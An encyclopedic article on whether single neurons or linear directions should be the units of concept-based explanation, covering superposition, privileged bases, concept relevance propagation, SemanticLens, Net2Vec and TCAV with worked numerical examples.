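# Single neurons or directions as the units of concept-based explanation

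## Neurons, directions and concepts: the background

Concept-based explanation is a family of methods for describing how a trained neural network reaches its outputs in terms that people use, such as fur, stripes or a plural subject. It belongs to the field of explainable AI. In work on language models, it overlaps with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms that a network has learned. The inside of a network is a long list of numbers, so anyone using these methods must first decide which numbers, or which combinations of them, stand for a concept. They can use single neurons or weighted combinations of neurons, known as directions.

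### What a layer holds

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers from the layer before and produces a new list, its activations. A neuron is one entry in that list. In an example from *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), a layer of three neurons receives the numbers 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first neuron has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its weighted sum is about 0.67. It then applies a nonlinearity, here the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The same calculation gives 1.57 for the second neuron. The third has a sum of about −3, which the ReLU turns into zero. The layer's activations for this input are (0.67, 1.57, 0).

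Most networks that process images are convolutional, and in these networks "neuron" can mean two things. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position of the image, producing a grid of numbers called a channel, with one number for each position. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers call the whole channel a neuron, while others use the word for a single position in the grid. Work on concepts usually follows the first usage, because a filter that responds to fur should count as one unit wherever the fur appears in the image. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) also counts a filter as a neuron in a broader sense, and describes the neuron as the smallest entity in a network that can represent a concept.

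The three activations (0.67, 1.57, 0) are also the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. Similarly, a layer of n neurons has an n-dimensional activation space with one axis per neuron, and each input to the network corresponds to a point in it. A direction is an arrow in this space. Moving along it usually changes the activations of several neurons at once, in fixed proportions. Each axis is also a direction, along which only one neuron's activation changes. The neuron view and the direction view can therefore both describe concepts as directions, but they differ on whether the axes deserve special status.

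### What a concept-based explanation delivers

The older way to explain a single prediction is a heatmap that marks the pixels the prediction depended on. A heatmap over a bird's head does not show whether the colour or the shape of the eye made the difference. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that splits the heatmap by concept. For one picture of a dog, concept relevance propagation ranked "fur" above "eye".

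A concept-based explanation reports which concepts the network used, where they were in the input, and how much each contributed to the prediction. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that recognises a flamingo from "feather", "red color" and "water". Each concept comes with a heatmap, a set of reference images that show what the unit responds to, and a relevance score, which is its share of the score for "flamingo". Relevance differs from activation. A unit for water may be strongly active in a picture full of water but contribute little to the prediction.

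All of this presupposes a list of units. Before anyone can compute the relevance of "feather", something in the layer has to be "feather".

### Choosing the units: a(x) = U v(x)

Dreyer and colleagues write the choice as one equation:

a(x) = U v(x)

Here x is the input and a(x) is the list of the layer's n activations. U is a matrix with n rows and m columns, and each column is the direction of one concept. The list v(x) gives the strength of each of the m concepts in the input. Written out, the equation is a = v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₘuₘ, so the layer's activations are a sum of concept directions, each scaled by its concept's strength.

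If U is the identity matrix, each column is an axis, v equals a, and every neuron is a concept. Dreyer and colleagues choose this U because it is simple and reconstructs the activations exactly. Unless it only reorders or rescales the neurons, any other U makes at least some concepts combinations of neurons. The standard method for finding its columns from labelled examples, described by Lee and colleagues, trains a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations for images with a concept, for example stripes, from those for images without it. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is called a concept activation vector, or CAV. Other methods find the columns from unlabelled activations. The best known is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild each activation from a few directions chosen from a large set.

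The shape of U determines how closely v can represent the activations and whether v is unique. If U is square and its columns are perpendicular and of unit length, then v = Uᵀa and no information is lost. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) uses such a matrix as a virtual layer, which maps the activations into the new coordinates and straight back, so the network computes the same function. With fewer columns than neurons, the sum can usually match the activations only approximately. With more columns than neurons, many different lists v give the same a, so the method needs an additional rule to choose among them, typically a preference for lists with few nonzero entries.

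The strength of a concept also depends on which other columns are in U, unless the columns are perpendicular. For example, adding a direction for "wet feather" may change the strength of "feather" on an input, even though the network's activations on that input are the same.

### Polysemanticity, distribution, superposition

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to a single concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. A concept has a distributed representation if several neurons carry it together. A feature is a property that the network represents, whether or not people have a name for it. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. Researchers often conflate polysemanticity, distributed representation and superposition, but a layer of two neurons is enough to show how they differ.

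Suppose the two neurons represent fur along the direction (1, 1)/√2 and water along (1, −1)/√2, where dividing by √2 gives each direction a length of 1. Fur on its own, at strength 1, sets both neurons to 0.71. Water on its own, at the same strength, sets the first neuron to 0.71 and the second to −0.71. (A ReLU would cut off the negative value, but the activation functions of many language models let some negative values through.) Both neurons respond to both concepts, so both neurons are polysemantic and both concepts are distributed. There is no superposition, because two concepts fit into two dimensions without overlap. A picture with fur at strength 3 and water at strength 1 gives activations of (2.83, 1.41). Adding the two activations and dividing by √2 recovers 3 for fur, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2 recovers 1 for water, so neither concept interferes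 with reading the other. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use the same 45-degree rotation to illustrate that polysemantic responses depend on the coordinate system, whereas the overlap between two directions stays the same under any rotation.

A third concept, snow, along (1, 0) overlaps with both fur and water, because two dimensions have no room for a third perpendicular direction. Snow alone at strength 1 produces the state (1, 0), but so do fur and water together at 0.71 each. Anyone who measures fur along its own direction will therefore read 0.71 in a picture that has snow but no fur, an effect called interference. If the concepts are sparse, meaning each is rarely present, pictures with two of them at once are rarer still, and a decoder that picks a single concept will mostly be right.

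Shi and colleagues adopt the definition from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026). It requires every feature's direction to overlap with that of at least one other, and a single decoder to recover each feature's value to within a stated tolerance. Two directions in a plane that are neither perpendicular nor parallel satisfy this definition, so the claim that features outnumber dimensions needs a separate count.

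A polysemantic neuron is weak evidence of superposition. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) call polysemanticity and distribution local notions, since a researcher can demonstrate them on one neuron or one feature. Superposition is global, because showing it conclusively requires identifying more features than there are neurons. Inferring polysemanticity from superposition is safer, because if a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features.

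Superposition may not always involve distributed representation. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) classes it as a subtype of distributed representation, but Gurnee and colleagues imagine an exception. In a layer of 100 neurons, each neuron represents one feature of Python code and one of romance novels, so the layer represents 200 features, each on a single neuron. The rest of the network can distinguish the two features on a neuron because the two kinds of text never occur together. Gurnee and colleagues grant that this could still be called a distributed representation if the signal for the kind of text counts as part of each feature.

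Whether a neuron is polysemantic also depends on what counts as "unrelated". A neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons is a cutlery neuron, which Gurnee and colleagues call faceted, while one that responds to dice and poetry is polysemantic. They admit that the line between the two is currently subjective.

### Privileged bases

The usual reason for expecting concepts to line up with neurons is that some layers have a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture singles out. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea using word embeddings, which lack such a basis. These are the vectors that represent a language model's input words, and they pass straight into a matrix multiplication. If we apply any invertible linear map to all of them and build its inverse into the next matrix, the model behaves identically, although every coordinate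 now means something else. There is therefore no reason to look for meaning in the individual coordinates.

A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately removes this freedom. The ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the same point is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the choice of axes affects what the layer computes. This makes training more likely to align features with neurons but does not guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues treat a privileged basis as the minimum condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable.

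### Three claims inside the direction view

People who say that concepts are directions usually mean three things: that concepts are linear, that they are not aligned with neurons, and that they outnumber neurons. Each can be true without the next. Elhage and colleagues make similar distinctions in a list of properties that a representation may have. They expect linearity to be widespread but alignment with neurons to hold only sometimes.

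Under the linearity assumption, each concept has a direction, and the layer's state is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the strength of its concept. The strengths can be arbitrarily nonlinear functions of the input. The main argument for linearity is that each neuron in the next layer begins by computing a weighted sum, so it can pick out a direction in one step, while a concept stored nonlinearly would take further computation to extract. Both the neuron view and the direction view depend on linearity.

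Whether linearity holds can depend on which concepts researchers look for. Gurnee and colleagues describe a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. At first, researchers could read the state of the board from its activations only with nonlinear probes (a probe is a small classifier trained on activations). Researchers later found a linear representation when they probed for whether a square belonged to the current player or the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white.

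Non-alignment is the claim that the directions lie off the axes. Fur and water in the two-neuron layer are linear and non-aligned, and they do not outnumber the neurons. If real layers were like this, neurons would be the wrong units, but the fix would be simple because some square matrix U would recover every concept without losing information.

Of the three claims, only the claim that concepts outnumber neurons involves superposition. If it is true, a square matrix U is not enough, interference between concepts is unavoidable, and the concepts' strengths have to be inferred. This claim is also the hardest to establish in a trained network, because nobody can list the network's features in advance. Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in small artificial networks whose features they had chosen. Prieto and colleagues object that the standard account, which assumes sparse and uncorrelated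 features, is incomplete for realistic text, where features tend to occur together.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. If a CAV separates striped from unstriped images very well, that is evidence that the layer represents stripes linearly. It doesn't show whether a single neuron would have done nearly as well, and it is irrelevant to how many other concepts the layer holds.

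The direction view still relies partly on the neuron. Elhage and colleagues' working definition of a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They decline to define features as human-understandable concepts, since a network might learn something that people do not yet understand.

### What "neuron" refers to in a language model

Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer "neuron" can refer to three different places. The model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each of them, the residual stream, which runs through all the layers as a running total. Each layer adds to it twice. An attention block brings in information from other tokens. Then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each token separately. Leaving out normalisation and bias terms, the MLP step is:

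h = σ(W_in r),  m = W_out h,  new r = r + m

The MLP maps the residual stream r to a usually wider inner layer, applies the nonlinearity σ to each coordinate to get h, and projects h back to the width of the stream. Many recent models also multiply h, coordinate by coordinate, by a second linear function of r before projecting it back, which is one way a neuron can take large negative values.

| Place | What it holds | Does a nonlinearity act on each coordinate? |
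|---|---|---|
| MLP activations, h | The inner layer, after σ | Yes |
| MLP output, m | Sums of columns of W_out, weighted by h | No |
| Residual stream, r | The running total of all outputs so far | No |

Strictly speaking, only the coordinates of h are neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues reserve the word for them. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) describes one such neuron in a model that has to choose between singular and plural verbs. The neuron detects a signal for the subject's grammatical number, which attention has carried over from an earlier word. When the neuron's activation is negative, its output weights push the residual stream towards singular verb forms and away from plural ones.

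In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the word more freely. They speak of a neuron basis in all three places, but they distinguish between the places and measure the difference. On a subject-verb agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit (a small set of units that accounts for the behaviour) needed about a hundred times fewer units when they drew it from the MLP activations than from the MLP outputs. They point out that earlier comparisons between neurons and learned directions had used the outputs. Readers who see a claim that neurons make poor units should therefore check which coordinates the experiment tested.

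Superposition also differs between the residual stream and the neurons of an MLP. In the residual stream, as Gurnee and colleagues explain, the model stores features it has already computed in fewer dimensions than there are features, until a later layer uses them. In an MLP, superposition would mean computing new features with fewer neurons than features. The nonlinearity then adds interference of its own, and this kind is less well understood.

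In trained models, the coordinates of the residual stream are not arbitrary, although the argument from rotation implies that they should be. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation with a language model of 12 million parameters, which showed no privileged basis in the residual stream when trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam.

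## The case for treating each neuron as a concept

Researchers have developed the neuron view furthest for image classifiers. These networks usually apply a ReLU to every channel, so their layers have a privileged basis. Much of this work comes from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, where Reduan Achtibat, Maximilian Dreyer, Sebastian Lapuschkin, Wojciech Samek and others have built a series of explanation methods that treat single neurons, or whole channels in convolutional layers, as concepts.

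Networks that learn to classify images develop neurons whose responses people can name, although nobody trained the networks to have them. Achtibat and colleagues start from this observation, which many others have also made. They cite reports of neurons for edges and textures in early layers, and for objects and even emotions in later ones. Some neurons respond to the same concept in photographs, cartoons and images of its written name. Achtibat and colleagues claim only that "a non-negligible amount" of neurons are like this, and they add that naming a neuron is often subjective.

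### Tracing a prediction through one channel

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) extends an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP takes the network's score for a class and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. Suppose neuron j has relevance Rⱼ. Each neuron i in the layer below contributed zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to j's weighted sum zⱼ, where aᵢ is the activation of i and wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. LRP gives i the same fraction of the relevance as it contributed to the sum:

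Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

The relevance of i is the total of what it receives from all the neurons above it. For each j the fractions add up to 1, so every layer has the same total relevance, which is LRP's conservation rule. This is exact only if there are no bias terms, because a bias is part of zⱼ and its share of the relevance goes to no neuron. Contributions can also be negative, and if they nearly cancel the positive ones, zⱼ is close to zero and the fractions become huge. Researchers therefore use modified versions of the propagation rule in different layers.

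In a small example network, the image has four pixels, each with the value 1. A fur channel has a weight of 0.5 on every pixel, so its activation is 2. An eye channel has a weight of 1 on the fourth pixel and 0 on the others, so its activation is 1. The score for "dog" is 3 × fur + 4 × eye = 10. The fur channel contributes 6 of the 10 and the eye channel 4, and these contributions are their relevances. Each pixel supplied a quarter of the fur channel's activation, so each receives a quarter of its relevance, which is 1.5. The eye channel's relevance all goes to the fourth pixel, the only one that contributed to its activation.

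| Relevance passing through | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur channel only | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Eye channel only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Both channels | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 10 |

The LRP heatmap in the bottom row is brightest on the eye, although fur contributed more to the score. Achtibat and colleagues found the same pattern in a real picture of a dog, where the eye's relevance fell on a small area and dominated the combined heatmap.

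CRP recovers the upper rows with a mask. Once the relevance has reached the layer that contains the fur channel, CRP sets the relevance of every other channel in that layer to zero and continues backwards, so the pixels receive only relevance that passed through the fur channel. LRP does something similar at the output, where it starts from the score for "dog" and ignores the other classes. CRP can also combine masks. Keeping two channels in one layer preserves relevance that passed through either of them, while keeping one channel in each of two layers preserves only relevance that passed through both.

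In a convolutional layer, the mask keeps a channel's whole grid of positions, and the channel's relevance is the sum over that grid. The neuron view is an explicit assumption here. "For simplicity", Achtibat and colleagues write, one can assume that "each filter channel is associated to exactly one latent concept". The backward pass does not depend on this assumption. If a channel responds to two unrelated things, its relevance is still computed correctly, but the concept name attached to it would be wrong.

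For a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker, the method gave a much more detailed explanation than a single heatmap. It linked two channels for dots to the bird's torso, a channel for elongated dots and stripes to its wings, and channels for a red spot and for black eyes to its head. The dotted texture was the most relevant feature. The method can also split one channel's relevance among the channels of the layer below. For a picture of a bee-eater, it split the relevance of a channel that Achtibat and colleagues named "animal on branch" among several lower channels, including those for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

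### Choosing reference images by relevance

CRP's heatmaps show where a channel mattered but not what it represents. The usual way to find out is activation maximisation, which ranks a set of images by how strongly they activate the channel and displays the top few. Achtibat and colleagues rank the images by the channel's relevance instead, and call this relevance maximisation.

The two rankings can differ because later layers may not use a strong activation. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) from two channels. An image with x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 6 activates both channels strongly, but the neuron outputs zero, so neither channel receives relevance through it. An image with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 activates them less, but the neuron outputs 1 and both channels receive relevance. In one channel of a trained ResNet (a common type of convolutional network), the correlation between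 the average activation and the average relevance of its positions was only 0.11.

One channel in VGG-16, another widely used image classifier, seems to detect thin white lines when images are ranked by activation, because the top images show spider webs and whiskers. When images are ranked by relevance, the top ones mostly show written characters. These images led Achtibat and colleagues to discover that the network was using watermarks as a clue to classes such as "safe". The researchers then switched off the most relevant channels to test how much the network depended on the watermark.

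Another VGG-16 channel is polysemantic, responding to both cars and coarse patterns. It activated most on images of brightly coloured vehicles, bananas and artichokes, but was most relevant for the classes alligator, limousine and crocodile. It was the second most relevant channel in its layer for the top alligator image, with 5.1% of the layer's relevance, but 27th for the ambulance image that activated it most, with 0.8%.

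Relevance maximisation was also more stable. A channel has many positions, so researchers must rank images by either the sum or the maximum over positions. For a channel that the network used mostly in sea scenes, ranking by maximum activation selected the legs of long-haired dogs, while ranking by summed activation or by either relevance measure selected sea scenes. Across VGG-16, the choice between sum and maximum generally affected relevance rankings less than activation rankings.

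The name a researcher gives a channel depends on how the images were ranked. "Thin white lines" and "written characters" both describe the same channel, which the network also used for a puma's whiskers. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that a short list of images can miss a polysemantic neuron's second concept. One of their remedies is to rank the images separately for each class. For one channel, this gave strawberries, red-striped ambulances and the red combs of hens, so the channel is easy to interpret as "red".

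### The user study

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether people without a background in AI could use these explanations. They trained two image classifiers, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the picture. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk saw explanations of predictions on images with the border and had to decide whether the border had influenced the prediction. One of five groups of 25 participants saw CRP heatmaps with reference images chosen by relevance. The other four saw ordinary heatmaps from LRP, Grad-CAM, SHAP or Integrated Gradients, with one method per group.

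With CRP, participants recognised the border's influence in 89.1% of the cases where it existed and correctly ruled it out in 72.6% of the cases where it did not. The figures were 74.9% and 52.6% for Grad-CAM, the second-best method, and 53.7% and 49.7% for Integrated Gradients, close to guessing. CRP's accuracy advantage over every other method was statistically significant. Participants nevertheless rated its explanations the least clear, perhaps because they contain more information. The group using Integrated Gradients was the most confident and the least accurate.

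The study is good evidence that reference images and separate heatmaps help people detect a flaw they have been told about. It does not show that neurons work better than directions, because no group saw explanations built from directions. A black border is also easy to recognise and name, unlike some of the concepts in Achtibat and colleagues' examples. For a picture of a koala, four of the five most relevant channels pointed to the animal's face, and their function remained unclear.

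### Comparing a prediction with its class

A list of relevant concepts does not show whether the list is normal for the class. Prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), the method that Dreyer and colleagues developed, add this comparison. For each training image of a class, they compute the relevance of every neuron in a layer, which gives one vector ν per image. They then describe the vectors of the class with a Gaussian mixture model, a sum of bell-shaped clusters:

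p(ν) = λ₁N(μ₁, Σ₁) + λ₂N(μ₂, Σ₂) + …

Here μ is the centre of a cluster, Σ its shape and λ its weight in the mixture. Each cluster is a prototype, a typical way the network arrives at the class. For example, flamingos photographed from close up and from far away may form two clusters. The training image closest to a cluster's centre illustrates the prototype.

The difference ν − μ then shows what is unusual about a new prediction. Suppose a flamingo prototype has relevances of 4 for feather, 5 for red and 1 for water, and a new picture has 4, 2 and 3. The difference is (0, −3, 2), so the network relied less on red and more on water than usual. The mixture model also gives a probability density for ν, and a very low density marks the prediction as an outlier.

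On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the prototypes revealed errors in the training data. Tigers appeared under "tiger cat", buses under "passenger car", and leopard lacewing butterflies under "lacewing", which is a different insect. Other prototypes revealed shortcuts, such as dogs with tennis balls, and wolves or lynxes behind fences.

PCX could use any set of directions, but Dreyer and colleagues chose single neurons "to ensure exact reconstruction". They also chose relevances over activations because relevance filters out activity that does not affect the class. This choice separated the vectors for eight kinds of cat more clearly. The mixture model can flag an unusual prediction whatever the neurons mean, but describing that prediction as having "too little red" requires a neuron that represents only red.

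### The reasons for choosing neurons

The group's arguments are spread over several papers and partly implicit in how the methods work. As premises, they are:

1. The neurons' activations are the complete state of the layer, so describing the layer by its neurons loses nothing.
2. Each neuron has its own share of the score, and the shares add up.
3. Neurons require no labelled examples and no extra training.
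4. Every neuron receives a score and reference images, including neurons for concepts that nobody expected.
5. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately.
6. Neurons are the finest division of the layer that is available without fitting anything.

The first premise is the reason given for PCX, although other choices of U also reconstruct the activations exactly. Additivity makes it possible to compare concepts, total them over an image region, and trace them from layer to layer. It also allows coarser units, because a sum over several channels is still meaningful.

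The practical argument for treating each neuron as a concept is that it can be done without labels or further training. Concept activation vectors need labelled examples of each concept, and Network Dissection, an earlier method for naming neurons, needs images with detailed labels. CRP needs only the trained network and a set of images. On a single graphics card, Achtibat and colleagues took 21 minutes to rank 50,000 images for every channel in all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16. Masking the reference images took another 28 minutes. After that, explaining a prediction took less than a second, and computing heatmaps for all 512 channels of a layer took eight seconds.

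Recent work outside the Berlin group also aims to reduce computation. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) notes that sparse autoencoders and sparse probes usually require auxiliary models and a lot of computation, and proposes scoring single neurons in models of tabular data with measures from information theory. (A grandmother cell is a hypothetical brain cell that responds to just one concept, such as one's grandmother.) *ConceptTracer* (2026) presents an interactive tool that uses the same kind of measures to show how strongly and how selectively a neuron responds. Neither method requires training an auxiliary model, but both need labels because they compare neurons with concepts chosen in advance.

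The argument from coverage is clearest in Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. A concept activation vector or linear probe detects only a concept that the researcher thought to look for, so it could miss an unsuspected shortcut elsewhere in the layer. Going through every neuron covers the whole layer, although a person will only ever look at some of them. In one CRP explanation of a picture of a cat, the most relevant of 512 channels carried 5.8% of the relevance, so even several top channels can leave much of the score unexplained.

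LRP treats a ReLU as a layer in which each neuron connects only to itself, and passes the relevance straight through it. A direction that combines several neurons has no such one-to-one path, because the ReLU may set some of those neurons to zero and not others. Dreyer and colleagues also think that ReLUs make neurons easier to interpret, since a high activation can be associated with a specific pattern in the input. This argument is weaker for transformers, many of which use other nonlinearities.

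In the supplement to the CRP paper, Achtibat and colleagues assume, "for highest granularity and practicability", that each neuron or filter stands for a single concept. They present this as a convenient default, since they also allow a concept to be a set of filters, a direction or a subspace, and say that CRP could handle these by combining relevances.

One of their experiments shows why it can be useful to keep similar channels separate. Four VGG-16 channels all responded to buttons or keys. For pictures of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and the channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For laptops, the signs were reversed. The fourth channel had little relevance for either class but was highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard". Merging the four channels to simplify the explanation would have hidden what distinguished the classes.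 The experiment doesn't show that single channels are fine enough units, since one channel could itself combine several concepts.

None of the six premises establishes that a neuron stands for one concept, and Achtibat and colleagues concede that concepts can generally be assumed to be encoded by sets of filters. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) offers some theoretical support for single neurons by proving that, under suitable conditions, they recover single underlying variables of the data. If two systems have both recovered these variables from similar data, a neuron with a clear meaning in one should have a counterpart in the other. Across vision models, language models and recordings from macaque cortex, neurons with higher interpretability scores did tend to have closer matches in other systems, though one of the macaque comparisons gave a correlation of only 0.16, which was not statistically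 significant. The paper also urges caution about the gap between the theory and real networks, and such correlations don't show what proportion of neurons have a clear meaning.

### SemanticLens and the polysemantic neuron

Looking through reference images by hand is impractical for a network with thousands of neurons. SemanticLens automates this with CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a common space, where a picture of a dog lies close to the word "dog". For each neuron, Dreyer and colleagues collect the images that activate it most, crop them to the parts that matter, and average their CLIP vectors. About 30 images per neuron are enough for a stable average. A user can then search for neurons by typing a word, or have the software give each neuron the closest label from a list. If no label matches a neuron better than an empty text does, the neuron stays unlabelled.

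In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, searches found neurons for watermarks, bioluminescence and people with dark skin, and labelling found more than a hundred neurons related to dogs. An audit of the class "ox" found neurons for curved horns and rough fur, but also for palm trees, carts and Indian people, which often appear in the ox photographs.

Dreyer and colleagues checked the finding against the network's output, using generated images that contained the three background features. Images with only one of the features had "ox" scores that were easy to tell from those of real ox pictures. When all three appeared together, "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for over half of the images. The audit of neurons had therefore identified features that affected the network's predictions. In a wider audit of 26 classes, none relied only on valid concepts.

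The average vector is a poor description of a polysemantic neuron. If half of a neuron's images show dogs and half show trumpets, the average lies between the two and may match neither label well. SemanticLens does not split such neurons, but it does measure how polysemantic they are. It sorts the neuron's images into two clusters, adds up the CLIP vectors in each, and computes

polysemanticity = 1 − cos(cluster 1, cluster 2)

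Two clusters with the same theme point in nearly the same direction and give a polysemanticity score close to 0, while unrelated themes give a higher score. In user studies with more than 200 participants, the measures of polysemanticity, clarity and similarity all had correlations above 0.74 with human judgements. The polysemanticity score depends on which themes CLIP represents as similar, and it cannot show how many concepts a neuron has because it always uses two clusters.

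The measures varied widely across common image models. VGG-16 had several polysemantic neurons, which made it harder to audit. The narrow ResNet18 was more polysemantic than wider models, and Dreyer and colleagues suggest that it may have too few neurons for its concepts. Neurons in vision transformers were less clear than those in ResNets. Longer training made neurons clearer, and penalizing activations during training made them both clearer and less polysemantic.

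They respond to polysemantic neurons by measuring polysemanticity, inspecting neurons that fit no label, and choosing or training networks with less of it. For networks that can't be retrained, they note that SemanticLens also works on the directions of a sparse autoencoder. Training a network for clearer neurons gives up some of the neuron view's practical advantage of working on any finished network without further training.

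A test on a skin cancer classifier shows a limit of labelling neurons. Dreyer and colleagues used SemanticLens to find that a VGG-16 network was using reddish skin, plasters and rulers as clues. They removed the 40 neurons they had labelled with these artefacts, out of 512 in the layer. Accuracy on clean images of melanoma rose slightly, from 71.4% to 72.8%. But when they tinted images of other skin conditions red, accuracy on those images still fell by over 20%. The network's sensitivity dropped greatly only when they retrained it on images with artefacts added at random. The labelling may have missed neurons that responded to red among other things, or the network may have represented red across many neurons, none of which looked like a red neuron by itself.

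## The case for concepts as directions in superposition

If many neurons in the skin cancer classifier represented red together, examining them one at a time would miss much of that representation, but red could still have a direction in activation space. The case for directions begins with evidence that combinations of neurons represent concepts better than single neurons do, and goes on to the stronger claim that a layer can represent more features than it has neurons.

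### Distributed representations and Net2Vec

The idea that a concept need not have its own unit is decades old. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) use the term "local representation" for a network with one computing element per entity. They thought many people assumed this was the best design because such networks are easy to understand and build. In a distributed representation, each unit is part of the patterns for many entities. Paul Smolensky formalised a related idea, in which a network stores several items at once by adding their patterns over the same units.

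In coarse coding, each unit responds to a broad range of items, so only the combination of active units identifies an item. This works only if the items are sparse, because when too many are crowded together, their joint pattern no longer shows which ones are present. The argument for superposition also depends on sparsity.

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how much a combination of filters adds to the best single filter. They worked mainly with AlexNet, an early image classifier, and with Broden, a collection of over 60,000 images labelled with colours, materials, objects and other concepts. For 682 concepts the labels mark the exact pixels, so the researchers could test how well a filter picks them out. They marked the positions where the filter's activation was in its top 0.5%, and divided the overlap between the marked area and the true area by the total area that the two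 cover. For combinations, they learned a weight wₖ for each filter k:

M(x) = σ(Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ])

Here Aₖ is the filter's activation at a position and Tₖ is its threshold. The bracket is 1 where the activation exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Setting one weight to 1 and the others to 0 gives back the single filter. In a second task covering 1,189 concepts, Fong and Vedaldi used each filter's average activation over an image to predict whether the image contained a given concept.

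| Concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best filter | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the concept's pixels | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Detecting the concept in the image | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

A single filter is a special case of a combination, so the best possible combination can never do worse than a single filter. When a learned combination did do worse, the problem was therefore in fitting the weights. Of 133 such failures in the fifth layer's detection task, 103 were for concepts with at most 20 positive training images. Because combinations include single filters, a small win for them would be unsurprising. However, some of the gaps were large, and Fong and Vedaldi scored both methods on held-out images. Even for colours, combinations did up to four times as well as single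 filters.

The combinations could be small. In the fifth layer, performance at marking a concept's pixels peaked with 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Detection needed more filters, but performance levelled off by about 50 for most categories. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) later compared its own method with single filters, full Net2Vec vectors, and Net2Vec vectors restricted to 16 filters.

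Many filters also served several concepts. One filter in the fifth layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. About 15% of the filters in the first layer were the best single choice for at least 20 of the 682 concepts. Some sharing is inevitable in this count because the layer has only 64 filters, which averages 10.7 concepts per filter.

Fong and Vedaldi found that a concept's weights depended on the task used to fit them. The nearest concept to "dog" was "cat" when they trained the weights to mark the pixels showing a dog, and "muzzle" when they trained them to detect whether an image contained one. Both sets of weights are reasonable descriptions of how AlexNet represents dogs, so researchers who report a direction need to describe how they obtained it.

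### TCAV: measuring the effect of a direction

A layer may contain a concept that the rest of the network doesn't use. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which measures whether a class score responds to changes along a concept's direction.

A user collects images of the concept, such as striped objects (as few as 30 in some of Kim and colleagues' experiments), and a set of random images. The user runs both sets through the network up to the chosen layer and fits a linear classifier to separate their activations. The CAV, v, has a length of 1 and points towards the concept's side of the classifier's boundary. In a convolutional layer, Kim and colleagues treat every position of every channel as a separate coordinate, so their vectors can also capture where in the image a concept tends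 to appear. Net2Vec can't capture this because it uses a single weight per channel.

The next step is to move the activations a slightly along v and see how the class score s changes. The rate of change is the directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇s(a(x)) · v

The gradient ∇s gives the effect of each coordinate on the class score. Suppose a layer has two neurons, the gradient for "zebra" is (2, −1), and the direction for stripes is (0.8, 0.6). The sensitivity S is then 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so moving 0.1 along the stripes direction raises the zebra score by about 0.1. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive. If S is positive for 90 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.9. The TCAV score ignores the size of S, so a concept with a weak but consistent effect can score as high as one with a strong effect.

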